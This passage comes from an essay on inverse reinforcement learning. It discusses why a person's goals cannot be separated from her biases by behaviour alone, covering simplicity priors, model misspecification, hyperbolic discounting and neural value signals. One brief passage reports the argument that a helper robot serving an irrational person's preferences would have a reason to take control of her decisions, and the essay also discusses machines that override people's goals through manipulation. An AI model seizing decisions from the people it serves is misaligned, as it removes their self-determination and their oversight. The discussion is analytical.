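These are worst-case results for a helper that treats every reward function as possible, including one on which the coffee drinker wants her house to burn down. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising and take it as a reason to specify how observed rewards relate to true ones. For a planner, the least committal way to do that would be to assume only that simpler explanations are more likely.

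### Pairs that are simple but absurd

This preference for simpler explanations is called Occam's razor. Computer scientists often make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. One might hope that the simplest pair that fits the coffee drinker's behaviour is also the most sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument against this hope. They use two ingredients besides the planner $p_\pi$. The greedy planner $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else:

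$$p_g(R)(s)=\arg\max_a R(s,a),\qquad R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like the log-policy reward that fits any Boltzmann demonstrator, $R_\pi$ merely restates the behaviour. We negate a planner by reversing the sign of the reward function before the planner uses it, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. These definitions give three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, and the table compares them with the two sensible explanations of the coffee drinker.

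| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying coffee | Coffee | Does what she wants | Fill the pot |
| Failing to stop | No coffee | Gives in to cravings | Help her cut down |
| Indifferent, $(p_\pi,0)$ | Nothing | Follows her routine regardless | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy, $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | Takes the highest immediate reward | Keep her routine going |
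| Doubly negated, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | To do anything but what she does | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Disrupt her routine |

Double negation also works on sensible pairs. If $(p,R)$ fits her behaviour, then so does $(-p,-R)$, because the two sign reversals cancel. Every sensible explanation of what a person does therefore has a counterpart in which she wants the exact opposite and always fails in a way that produces the same behaviour.

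The programs for the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as a program for any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy is a million bits long. Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for her policy. So a program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. A few instructions are also enough to turn the program for her policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, so those programs need not be much longer than a million bits.

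Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language $c$-reasonable if conversions of this kind never lengthen the description of a pair by more than $c$. In such a language, they prove that

$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(p,R)+c$$

for every compatible pair $(p,R)$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The same bound holds for the other degenerate pairs. They also prove that $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ differ in complexity by at most $c$.

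Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that both results depend on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. That language would be strange, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable one.

The size of $c$ also matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit. A pair 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely, so a degenerate pair can be close to the shortest and still be very improbable. One conference reviewer raised a related worry about an earlier draft of the paper (NIPS, 2018). The draft guaranteed only that the degenerate pairs were among a certain number of the simplest, and that number grew exponentially with the constant.

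### Attempts to exclude them

One could answer that the doubly negated pairs are just ordinary explanations in different notation. Kalman's controllers minimised a cost, and no engineer would say they were trying and failing to maximise it. If someone always takes the action with the lowest number, it seems natural to call the numbers costs instead of rewards. We could require that a planner at least tend towards higher rewards before we call the reward function the demonstrator's.

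That requirement seems reasonable, and it removes the most perverse pairs. But it doesn't distinguish enjoying coffee from failing to stop, because a woman who fails to stop may still be good at pursuing her other goals. It also allows the greedy pair, whose planner is perfectly good at getting reward.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, since each degenerate pair puts almost all the complexity in one or the other. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that someone could combine the pairs, for example by treating the woman as indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the other half. They also consider measures that penalise slow programs. The greedy pair would be slow if its planner had to find the best action by running her policy once for each option, but a planner that can read the program that computes the reward can skip this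 search and just run her policy.

A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* suggests assuming both that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. The reply is that assuming simple values pushes an observer towards concluding that people have no preferences. Assuming competence creates a similar problem, because everyone perfectly fulfils the reward function $R_\pi$. An observer would need to know how good people are at getting what they want, and in which situations, but that is much of what the observer was trying to find out.

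### Is the sensible pair complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the "reasonable" pair is far from the simplest, in which case choosing the simplest pair would not find it. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They admit that their arguments about it are mostly qualitative, because a formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

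They argue first that human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each person's offer reflects a liking for chocolate and how much reflects "anchoring" on an irrelevant number, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the doubly negated pair implies that she makes a mistake of the same size at every step.

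They then argue that a sensible pair of goals and biases contains many contingent choices that even complete knowledge of behaviour wouldn't settle. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences between Americans' and Indians' explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that people's statements about their own values vary with the order of the questions. So an observer can't simply ask people which of their choices were mistakes.

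Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals and biases from behaviour without finding one.

These arguments suggest that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and they don't show that it has a shorter description that doesn't go through the sensible pair. Suppose the shortest program for the coffee drinker's policy stores her goals and weaknesses and computes what she does from both. A program for the indifferent pair would then contain all of that plus some extra instructions, so the sensible pair would be simpler. The proofs don't rule this out, so Occam's razor might be sufficient after all.

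The same reasoning would cause trouble in physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by applying a planner to a reward function. Physics has degenerate explanations too. The universe might have begun empty, under a law that lists every event in order, or the initial conditions might contain the whole list, with laws that do nothing. By a similar argument, both explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one. Physics is difficult and unfinished, but few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding its laws. Most expect the real laws and initial conditions to be the shortest way to generate the events.

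The best response for Armstrong and Mindermann draws on the information about mistakes. Let $B$ be a function that gives the amount of reward the coffee drinker forgoes in each state. Anyone who has the sensible pair can work out both her policy and $B$, so up to a small constant,

$$K(p,R)\ \ge\ K(\pi,B).$$

If no short program computes $B$ from her policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the policy by whatever $B$ adds. The earlier draft made this an explicit assumption. The same reviewer called it strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response.

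I don't think this response is enough, because it works only if we already know something about how her behaviour arises. If the shortest program for her policy already contains her goals and weaknesses as separate parts, specifying $B$ takes almost no extra code, but it could take a lot if the program contains nothing of the kind.

There are reasons to doubt that people have a reward in their heads that they try to maximise. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of reflexes, habits, drives and learning rules, with no part that corresponds to a reward function. A sensible pair would then be an interpretation added to that program, and the conjecture would probably be true. Even with a complete theory of the brain, people might disagree about which of its many components count as goals. But if people do have a recognisable goal and a separate process that pursues it imperfectly,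 Occam's razor is much more likely to work. The claim that simplicity is sufficient therefore assumes, in effect, a strong form of realism about reward.

Simplicity can also be useful without being sufficient. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives money only when other people are watching. We could keep the theory that he cares and add excuses for his behaviour, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous. People often judge each other's motives this way. But they don't rely on simplicity alone, because they never seriously consider the theory that he wants nothing.

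### Predicting people and helping them

Armstrong's post contrasts preferences with physics in a different way. He imagines a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours Einstein's theory, but no experiment could distinguish the two, so in practice it makes no difference which one we use.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make all the same predictions, but the choice between them matters if a machine will maximise the reward function from the one it adopts. A robot with the wrong explanation of the coffee drinker could predict her behaviour perfectly and still fill the pot every morning against her wishes.

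This difference comes from the purpose, not the subject matter. A psychologist who only wants to predict coffee sales can swap one pair of goals and biases for another as freely as a physicist can swap theories that make the same predictions. Swapping becomes risky whenever people care about something on which the theories disagree. For example, according to the discussion of Armstrong's post, someone who cared about angels might act differently after accepting the angel theory.

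An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper extends this to machines that change what people do. Suppose the coffee drinker normally has four cups, but an advertising campaign gets her to drink eight. She may have been rational throughout, with a reward function that favours eight cups once she has seen the advertisements. Or her goal may be unchanged, and the campaign has overridden it. Both explanations fit everything she does before and after the campaign. Armstrong and Mindermann say an action overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Whether the campaign informed or manipulated her therefore depends on which explanation we accept.

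Even a machine with the right pair of goals and biases might be dangerous. If the woman wants to stop drinking coffee and keeps failing, the machine could increase her reward by taking over the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot designed to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control from that person. They note that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

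### Whether there is a true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann write in their abstract of a "true decomposition" that simplicity can't distinguish from harmful alternatives. The phrase implies that one pair is correct. Their formal argument requires only the weaker idea of a pair that agrees with human judgements. Such a pair could still be incorrect, because everyone who knows the coffee drinker might agree that she wants to stop and be wrong.

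For a realist, the true pair is the one that matches how she makes her choices. On this view, the theorem shows that different causes can produce the same behaviour, which realists already believed. Evidence about her internal workings might settle which pair is true. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe a poker player whose program could show whether she wants to win money or to lose it to someone she fancies.

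But realists need to show more than that some inner cause exists. On Beck's view of a preference as a whole mechanism, the coffee drinker's craving seems to be part of what she prefers, and she can't fail to get what she prefers. To say that she wants to stop, a realist has to divide the mechanism into a part that sets her goals and a part that interferes with them. There may be a natural place to divide it, but showing that something real causes her choices doesn't show that there is one.

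Behaviourists about dispositions face a harder problem when the planner is unknown. With a known planner, they could say that the demonstrator's possible choices determined her reward up to a choice of units. But every pair of planner and reward that fits her policy fits all her possible choices, since the policy can cover every environment. If facts about reward are just facts about choices, nothing makes one of these pairs correct rather than another. A behaviourist can accept this and say that her behaviour has no true decomposition into planner and reward, which is close to what the original argument against IRL claimed.

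Like the earlier results, the theorem supports that conclusion only for someone who is already a behaviourist. Even a behaviourist can avoid the conclusion by stipulating a planner. Economists who work with revealed preference usually stipulate optimal choice, which makes the reward well defined again, up to the usual ambiguities. But this assumption makes it true by definition that the woman wants her coffee. That may suit a company that sells coffee, but it would be no use to a doctor whose patient has asked for help giving up coffee.

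Observing more of her choices would not by itself establish that she wants to stop, because the theorem applies to her whole policy. A behaviourist might object that wanting to stop would show if she joined a support group, asked her colleagues to hide the coffee and said that she wished she could quit. These facts would make it more natural to say that she is failing to stop, but they also fit a rival pair in which she wants coffee and joining the group was her mistake. To exclude this pair, the observer has to assume that joining a support group reveals a goal more reliably than drinking coffee does, or that people usually mean what they say about their wishes.

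Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions. They observe that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Fitting a model of a particular bias, such as impatience, also requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as biased.

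A realist would regard normative assumptions as guesses about hidden facts, and those guesses could be false even if everyone shared them. An interpretationist can regard the assumptions as part of what makes an attribution correct. Lewis's principles exclude the indifferent and doubly negated pairs, which give the coffee drinker no good reason for what she does, and charity counts against the theory that everyone secretly wants heroin. On the interpretationist view, someone who proposes a degenerate pair has stopped following the rules that give "wants" its meaning, so they haven't found a rival hypothesis about what the coffee drinker wants.

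This helps Dennett's version of interpretationism less, because the degenerate pairs compress the coffee drinker's behaviour almost as well as any pair can. His compression test can show that her behaviour has a pattern, but not how to divide that behaviour into goals and mistakes, unless the sensible division also gives the shortest description.

The evidence that standards of rationality vary is also a bigger problem for an interpretationist than for a realist. Armstrong and Mindermann use it to argue that a sensible pair must contain information about the culture and personality of whoever proposes it. If those standards partly determine what someone wants, the coffee drinker's goal might depend on who is interpreting her. An interpretationist can reduce the problem by accepting that some cases have no determinate answer. Almost everyone's standards rule out the theory that she wants to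 fail at everything she does, even if people disagree about whether she really wants to stop.

### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem from David Hume, who argued that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. In their comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

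Taken literally, the comparison doesn't work. "She wants to stop drinking coffee" is a descriptive claim. Someone could accept it and still deny that anyone ought to help her stop, just as we can know that a burglar wants to get into a house without concluding that we should let him in. Inferring her wants from her behaviour means moving from one description to another. The inference fails because many wants fit the same behaviour, as many diseases can fit the same symptoms.

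Further facts about what is the case could also close this gap, though not Hume's. If scientists discovered exactly how people turn goals into choices, we would know the planner and could use the earlier theorems to determine the reward up to certain ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring a reward requires assumptions about the planner, and on a realist view some of those assumptions could be ordinary hypotheses about psychology.

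The comparison works better when the observer has to call something a mistake. Saying that the coffee drinker is giving in to a craving implies that, by her own standards, she ought to do something else. If no psychological fact settles which standards are her own, the observer has to judge which of her inclinations should count. Interpretationists think every attribution of a goal involves such judgements, so they can accept more of the comparison than realists can.

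Hume's problem also arises when a machine acts on what it has inferred. Suppose we learned everything about the coffee drinker's brain and found both a strong desire for the next cup and a settled intention to give up coffee. We would then know why she drinks and why she regrets it, but the robot would still need a reason to serve the desire rather than the intention, or the reverse.

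## What a wrong model of human choice is wrong about

An observer who can't learn the planner from behaviour has to assume one, and IRL researchers readily admit that the ones they assume are wrong about people. They call the error misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it with two behavioural models. The demonstrator has a true reward $R^*$ and turns it into a policy by a rule $g$. The observer assumes a rule $f$ and, after unlimited observation, settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

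$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

The observer's model is misspecified if $f$ and $g$ are different rules.

The two sides of this equation are the same policy, so $(f,R_H)$ and $(g,R^*)$ fit the observed behaviour equally well. If the first pair is wrong and the second right, something besides that behaviour must make them so. Skalse and Abate write that the true relationship between a person's preferences and actions is "incredibly complex". But if preferences are only a summary of behaviour, the relationship is whatever rule we use to summarise it. Such a rule could be clumsy, but it is hard to see what would make it false.

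A model of human choice can be wrong about behaviour or about reward. It is wrong about behaviour if it predicts choices the demonstrator wouldn't make, and every account of reward allows for that error. It is wrong about reward if it attributes the wrong goal to the demonstrator, which can happen even when all its predictions are correct. In that case, only a realist about reward, or someone with a standard of interpretation, can say what the error is.

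Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a similar problem in statistics. If we fit a straight line to curved data, the best slope depends on which part of the curve we sampled, and there is no true slope to find. A person, by contrast, might have a utility function even if our model of her is wrong, but Steinhardt warns that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. If a shopper prefers cold drinks on warm days and the data don't include the temperature, a model might attribute her preference to something else that varies with the weather, or treat it as noise and move the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together. It could still predict similar purchases well.

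Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred value by its predictions across many possible circumstances, including ones that never arise. Any feature of a utility function that would affect an action in one of those circumstances then has to be right. This is close to behaviourism about dispositions. The test exposes errors about behaviour, but not an error about reward that would not change any choice.

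### A preference that reverses

The standard models give a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, which economists call exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. One version of hyperbolic discounting gives the reward a weight of $1/(1+t)$.

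A woman who discounts in this way can choose between a reward of 5 and a reward of 8 that arrives one step later. When the 5 is available immediately, the two are worth 5 and 8/2 = 4 to her, so she takes the 5. When both arrive five steps later, they are worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so she prefers the 8.

An exponential discounter never changes her mind like this. If the rewards are $x$ and $y$, she compares $x$ with $\gamma y$ when they are near, and $\gamma^5x$ with $\gamma^6y$ when they are far away. Dividing the second pair by $\gamma^5$ gives the first, so no constant values of $x$ and $y$ can explain both choices. Boltzmann noise doesn't help, because it moves the more distant choice closer to 50-50 without changing which option she takes more often. Exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees consistency over time, a result for which Skalse and Abate cite a 1955 proof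 by the economist Robert Strotz.

An observer who insists on exponential discounting has to add a reward that depends on how near the 5 is. With $\gamma=0.9$, the 8 is worth 7.2 when it is one step away, so taking the 5 immediately must bring an extra reward of more than 2.2. An extra reward of 3 would fit both choices. But the model then describes someone who enjoys taking the smaller reward as soon as it appears, and who loses nothing by doing so.

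We can test this by offering her a lock five steps before the 5 becomes available. If she accepts, she can't take the 5 and is sure to get the 8. The exponential model predicts that she will refuse the lock even if she has to give up nothing for it, because she expects a total of 8 on the spot, which is worth 4.7 to her now, while the locked reward is worth only 4.3. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees her own change of mind would give up as much as 0.31 in present value for the lock, the difference between the 8 (worth 1.14 to her now) and the 5 (worth 0.83). If she does give up something for the lock, the exponential model's prediction about her behaviour is wrong, and a behaviourist can reject the model.

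She might not foresee the change. Economists call a hyperbolic discounter "sophisticated" if she predicts her later choices correctly, and "naive" if she expects to stick to her present plan. A naive discounter expects to wait for the 8 anyway, so she wouldn't pay for a lock. Both models then predict that she will pay nothing and take the 5 when it comes. They still differ about her goal, since on one model she gives in to a temptation she didn't expect and on the other she gets what she wanted all along.

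### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge which wrong models still lead to the right reward. The weaker requires $R_H$ and $R^*$ to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A model is robust to a given error if the inferred reward always meets the chosen standard despite that error.

A wrong noise level is harmless by both standards. If the woman who goes to the gym chooses with $\lambda=1$ and the observer assumes $\lambda=2$, the observer doubles every gap between her action values. Her rewards of 0, −1, 1 and 0 come out as 0, −2, 2 and 0, which rank policies in the same order. A behaviourist wouldn't call this an error, since doubling the rewards and the noise together doesn't change her choices. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer uses the Boltzmann model, this is the only error about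 the demonstrator's choice rule that is harmless by the stronger standard. If the observer uses the entropy-bonus model, the only such error is a wrong weight on the bonus.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model also tolerates any demonstrator who might take any action but takes the best one most often. This excludes a coffee drinker who wants to stop but usually fails. The optimal-choice model tolerates no errors by either standard.

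None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law. The discount factor causes trouble because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to define it. Suppose the gym-goer's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. If the observer also assumes that the two actions ending at home have a reward of 0, the damage is slight, with inferred rewards of −0.98 for going to the gym and 1.02 for staying there. But potential shaping allows many other answers, including this one:

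- **Staying at home:** 0
- **Going to the gym:** 889
- **Staying at the gym:** −109
- **Going home:** −1,000

At a discount factor of 0.89, the large numbers cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. At 0.9 they no longer cancel, and going to the gym permanently is worth about −92. A helper who adopted these rewards but used her real discount factor would keep her at home for ever.

While the road is open, nothing she does shows that 0.89 is wrong, because some reward fits her behaviour at any discount factor. Suppose an observer who assumes 0.89 fits her behaviour at home on both roads, and at the gym on the open road. When the road is closed, the observer would predict that she leaves the gym about once in 11,000 occasions, but she leaves about once in 22,000. So even if the road never closes, a behaviourist about dispositions can call the discount factor wrong, but a behaviourist about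 actual choices can't.

### How far a small error can move the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found no guarantee that a nearly correct discount factor or transition law would lead to a similar ranking of policies. They had supposed in 2023 that it would.

To measure how far apart two rewards are, Skalse and Abate replace each reward $R$ with the equivalent one that has the smallest sum of squares, then scale it to length 1. If $s(R)$ is the result, the distance is

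$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert.$$

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, and so are almost all pairs of rewards. A small distance limits how much someone with one reward could lose if a helper pursued the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference, for any behavioural model that potential shaping doesn't affect, including all the standard ones.

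The same is true of the transition law when rewards can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One agent might get a reward of 1 for each result. Another might get −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, both agents behave the same way on the slippery floor. They would have opposite goals on a dry floor, but an observer who thinks the floor is dry can't tell from their behavior whether an agent likes or dislikes moving straight to the right.

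Small errors about the policy itself can be even worse. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by a reward gap of 0.01, with $\lambda=1$, chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If she prefers coffee by the same gap, she chooses tea 49.75% of the time. So an error of half a percentage point can reverse the goal we infer. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, because people are unlikely to care so little about everything. But they prove that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same overall size, since most of that size can consist of shaping that cancels out.

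These are worst-case theorems, and the worst cases tend to involve strange rewards. Most observers would not consider the hypothesis that a woman gains 889 by setting out for the gym and loses 1,000 by leaving it. In the second row of the earlier table of normalisations, where staying put has a reward of 0, the potential at the gym is only about 10, so a discount factor that is wrong by 0.01 shifts the implied rewards by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among those allowed. In their longer study of misspecification, they also mention experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, which found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that improving the model reduces those errors.

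Improving the model of choice can help, but even a nearly correct model doesn't protect the observer from inferring the wrong reward unless the observer also assumes something about which rewards a person could plausibly have. Like Lewis's principle of charity, that assumption limits which desires the observer can attribute to the person.

### Inferring goals and biases together

Researchers have also tried to infer a person's biases along with her goals. They can't separate the two from behaviour alone, so each attempt depends on what they assume.

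*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with a smoker who wants to quit, a case much like the coffee drinker's. Its program uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together. It allows for people who don't discount, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated ones.

The program observes people looking for lunch on a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. If someone takes the shortest route to the café but stops for donuts on the way, the program infers either that she chooses very noisily or that she is a naive discounter who gave in to temptation. If she takes a longer route to the café, she may be a sophisticated discounter avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and found the shop closed.

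In one test, the same person chooses donuts twice and once takes the long route to the café. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. The result suggests that people don't simply count visits, but it is weak evidence that most people draw the same conclusion as the program.

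Evans and colleagues could separate goals from biases here because they assumed that the utility of each meal stays the same wherever the person is standing, and allowed only a short list of possible biases. Their program left out the possibility that she might want donuts more when she is close to them, which would have fitted the trips without any bias. They also used human judgement as the standard of success, and they call for alternatives to it, which realists have more reason to want than interpretationists do.

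Steinhardt and Evans use a similar method to study procrastination. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last one. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and an observer wants to know how much she values finishing. Using a model that assumes noisily optimal choice, the observer becomes very confident after six days that she values finishing at less than 1. When she finally does the work, the observer infers that her choices are very noisy, and the estimate returns to about where it started. Using a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the observer never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing. This model again separates what she values from how she chooses by assumption: she values the finished task by a constant amount, and any reluctance beyond the unpleasantness of the work comes from discounting.

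Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors in how she pursues it could easily do worse. An algorithm optimized only to predict her actions might therefore infer the wrong goal. One objection is that the details of how she works would reveal her goal. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point out that simple language models that ignored grammar had long predicted the next word better than models that represented it.

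They also note that an observer has to decide what counts as a choice before inferring anything from it. For example, a video might show a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. A program will treat that movement as evidence of what the pilot values if it classifies it as an action, but not if it classifies it as a reflex.

### Learning the bias from data

A list of possible biases may leave out the one that explains a person's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but a program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student loves writing late at night.

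They tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on a grid, with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, overconfidence and short-sightedness. They assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption rules out some strange planners, but not one that minimizes whatever reward it is given, so they needed a further assumption.

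One version assumes that the observer already knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the reward in others. The other version assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and pushes the network towards optimal planning while it learns the planner and the rewards together. Both versions rely on these assumptions to separate the planner from the reward.

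Learning the planner could lead to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy hurt reward inference far more than learning the bias helped. An observer therefore did better with an exact planner, even with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator's rationality. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

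Better networks might solve the network's poor performance, which is an engineering problem, but the assumptions are harder to replace. Programmers gave the simulated demonstrator its reward and its bias, so they can give the observer some of the rewards. To use the same method on the coffee drinker, we would need situations where we already know what she wants. We may be able to infer what a professional tennis player wants from the rules of the game, but for most of life we would have to rely on our own judgement or on what the person tells us.

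### When the model of choice is correct

An observer who knows someone's bias exactly may still be unable to identify her goal. Skalse and Abate prove that if a demonstrator doesn't discount exponentially, her behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy, even for an observer who has the right model of her behaviour.

In their example, a woman is deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. She discounts by $1/(1+t)$, and she can go home at any point for a reward of 0. Before she buys, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive discounter buys the membership. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

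Another naive discounter gets a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. Buying and going home is worth 1 to her, and once she is a member, exercising is worth −1. The gaps between her options are the same as the first woman's in both situations, so a Boltzmann chooser would behave the same way with either set of rewards. But the first woman originally planned to exercise, while the second planned to go home. This couldn't happen with exponential discounting, because all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann policy in one environment rank policies in the same order.

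The observer could tell the two women apart if the contract required members to exercise. The membership would still be worth 1 to the first woman in advance, but only 0.5 to the second. The observer could then conclude that the first woman bought her membership to exercise. A helper still wouldn't know what to do when she wants to go home, because she ranks exercising first when she buys the membership and last when the time comes to use it. Skalse and Abate note that hyperbolic discounting leaves no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

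## Whether people and artificial agents represent a reward internally

The two gym members behave alike, although one buys her membership planning to exercise and the other planning to go home. If each woman's plan depends on numbers stored inside her, anyone who could read those numbers could tell the women apart. Neuroscientists have looked for such numbers in brains for more than twenty years, and computer scientists have more recently begun to look for them in language models.

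### What would count as a represented reward

A variable inside an agent represents how much the agent values its options if three conditions hold. First, the variable rises and falls with the value of the options, as estimated from the agent's choices. Second, the agent uses the variable to choose. Third, changing the variable changes many choices in the way a change in value would. For example, raising it for coffee makes the agent choose coffee more often over tea, over water and over a gamble on tea.

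The coffee drinker's pulse may quicken in proportion to how much she wants the cup. If a drug that slows her pulse leaves her choices unchanged, the pulse tracks value without contributing to choice. A nerve signal that moves her hand to the left contributes to choice but doesn't track how much she wants coffee, because the tea may be on the left. The planner's 20 stored numbers meet all three conditions. A row in the look-up agent's table fails the third, because it governs only one choice. Dietrich and List's kind of realism allows a preference to be spread over much of the brain, so the variable needn't be in one place.

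Such a variable reveals more about reward when it keeps more of the value. When the woman is at the gym, her action values are 10 for staying and 7.2 for leaving. An observer who could read all her action values, and knew where her actions led, could subtract the future value to get her reward. But she needs only the difference of 2.8 to choose. If she stores only the differences, the observer can't tell from them whether she enjoys the trip or merely puts up with it.

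### Value signals in the brain

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how they measured value. The monkeys generally preferred grape juice to apple juice. If a monkey offered one unit of grape or three of apple took the grape half the time, then one unit of grape was worth three of apple to that monkey.

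A neuron that tracked volume would respond more strongly to the apple juice in that pair, while one that tracked value should respond equally to both offers. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons that tracked value, whatever the juice. Some tracked the value of a single offer, and others tracked the value of the offer the monkey chose. The neurons that tracked a single offer's value matter most here, because their activity could be an input to the choice.

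A year later, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported that a neuron's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was available. We would expect this if the brain stored a value for each juice. If each juice has one value regardless of the alternatives, a monkey that chooses by those values can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

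The signal also seems to follow a reward's current value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. In people, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), activity in part of the same region tracks the rate at which they trade money against looking at attractive faces.

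### The case against stored values

All of this evidence is correlational. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that it doesn't establish that the brain stores values. By value, Hayden and Niv mean a single number for an item's worth, on one scale for all goods, that the item has even when it isn't being compared with others. They accept that brains can compute such numbers when necessary, but doubt that choice normally works that way.

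Valuable offers also attract attention, cause arousal and prompt more vigorous movement, so neurons involved in any of these will appear to track value. Even neurons that only identify the juice can appear to track value, because in an experiment with three juices, some will happen to respond most to the best and least to the worst. Hayden and Niv also cite studies in which the response did depend on the other rewards available. In one from 1999, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, so their response looks more like the result of comparing the two rewards than an input to that comparison.

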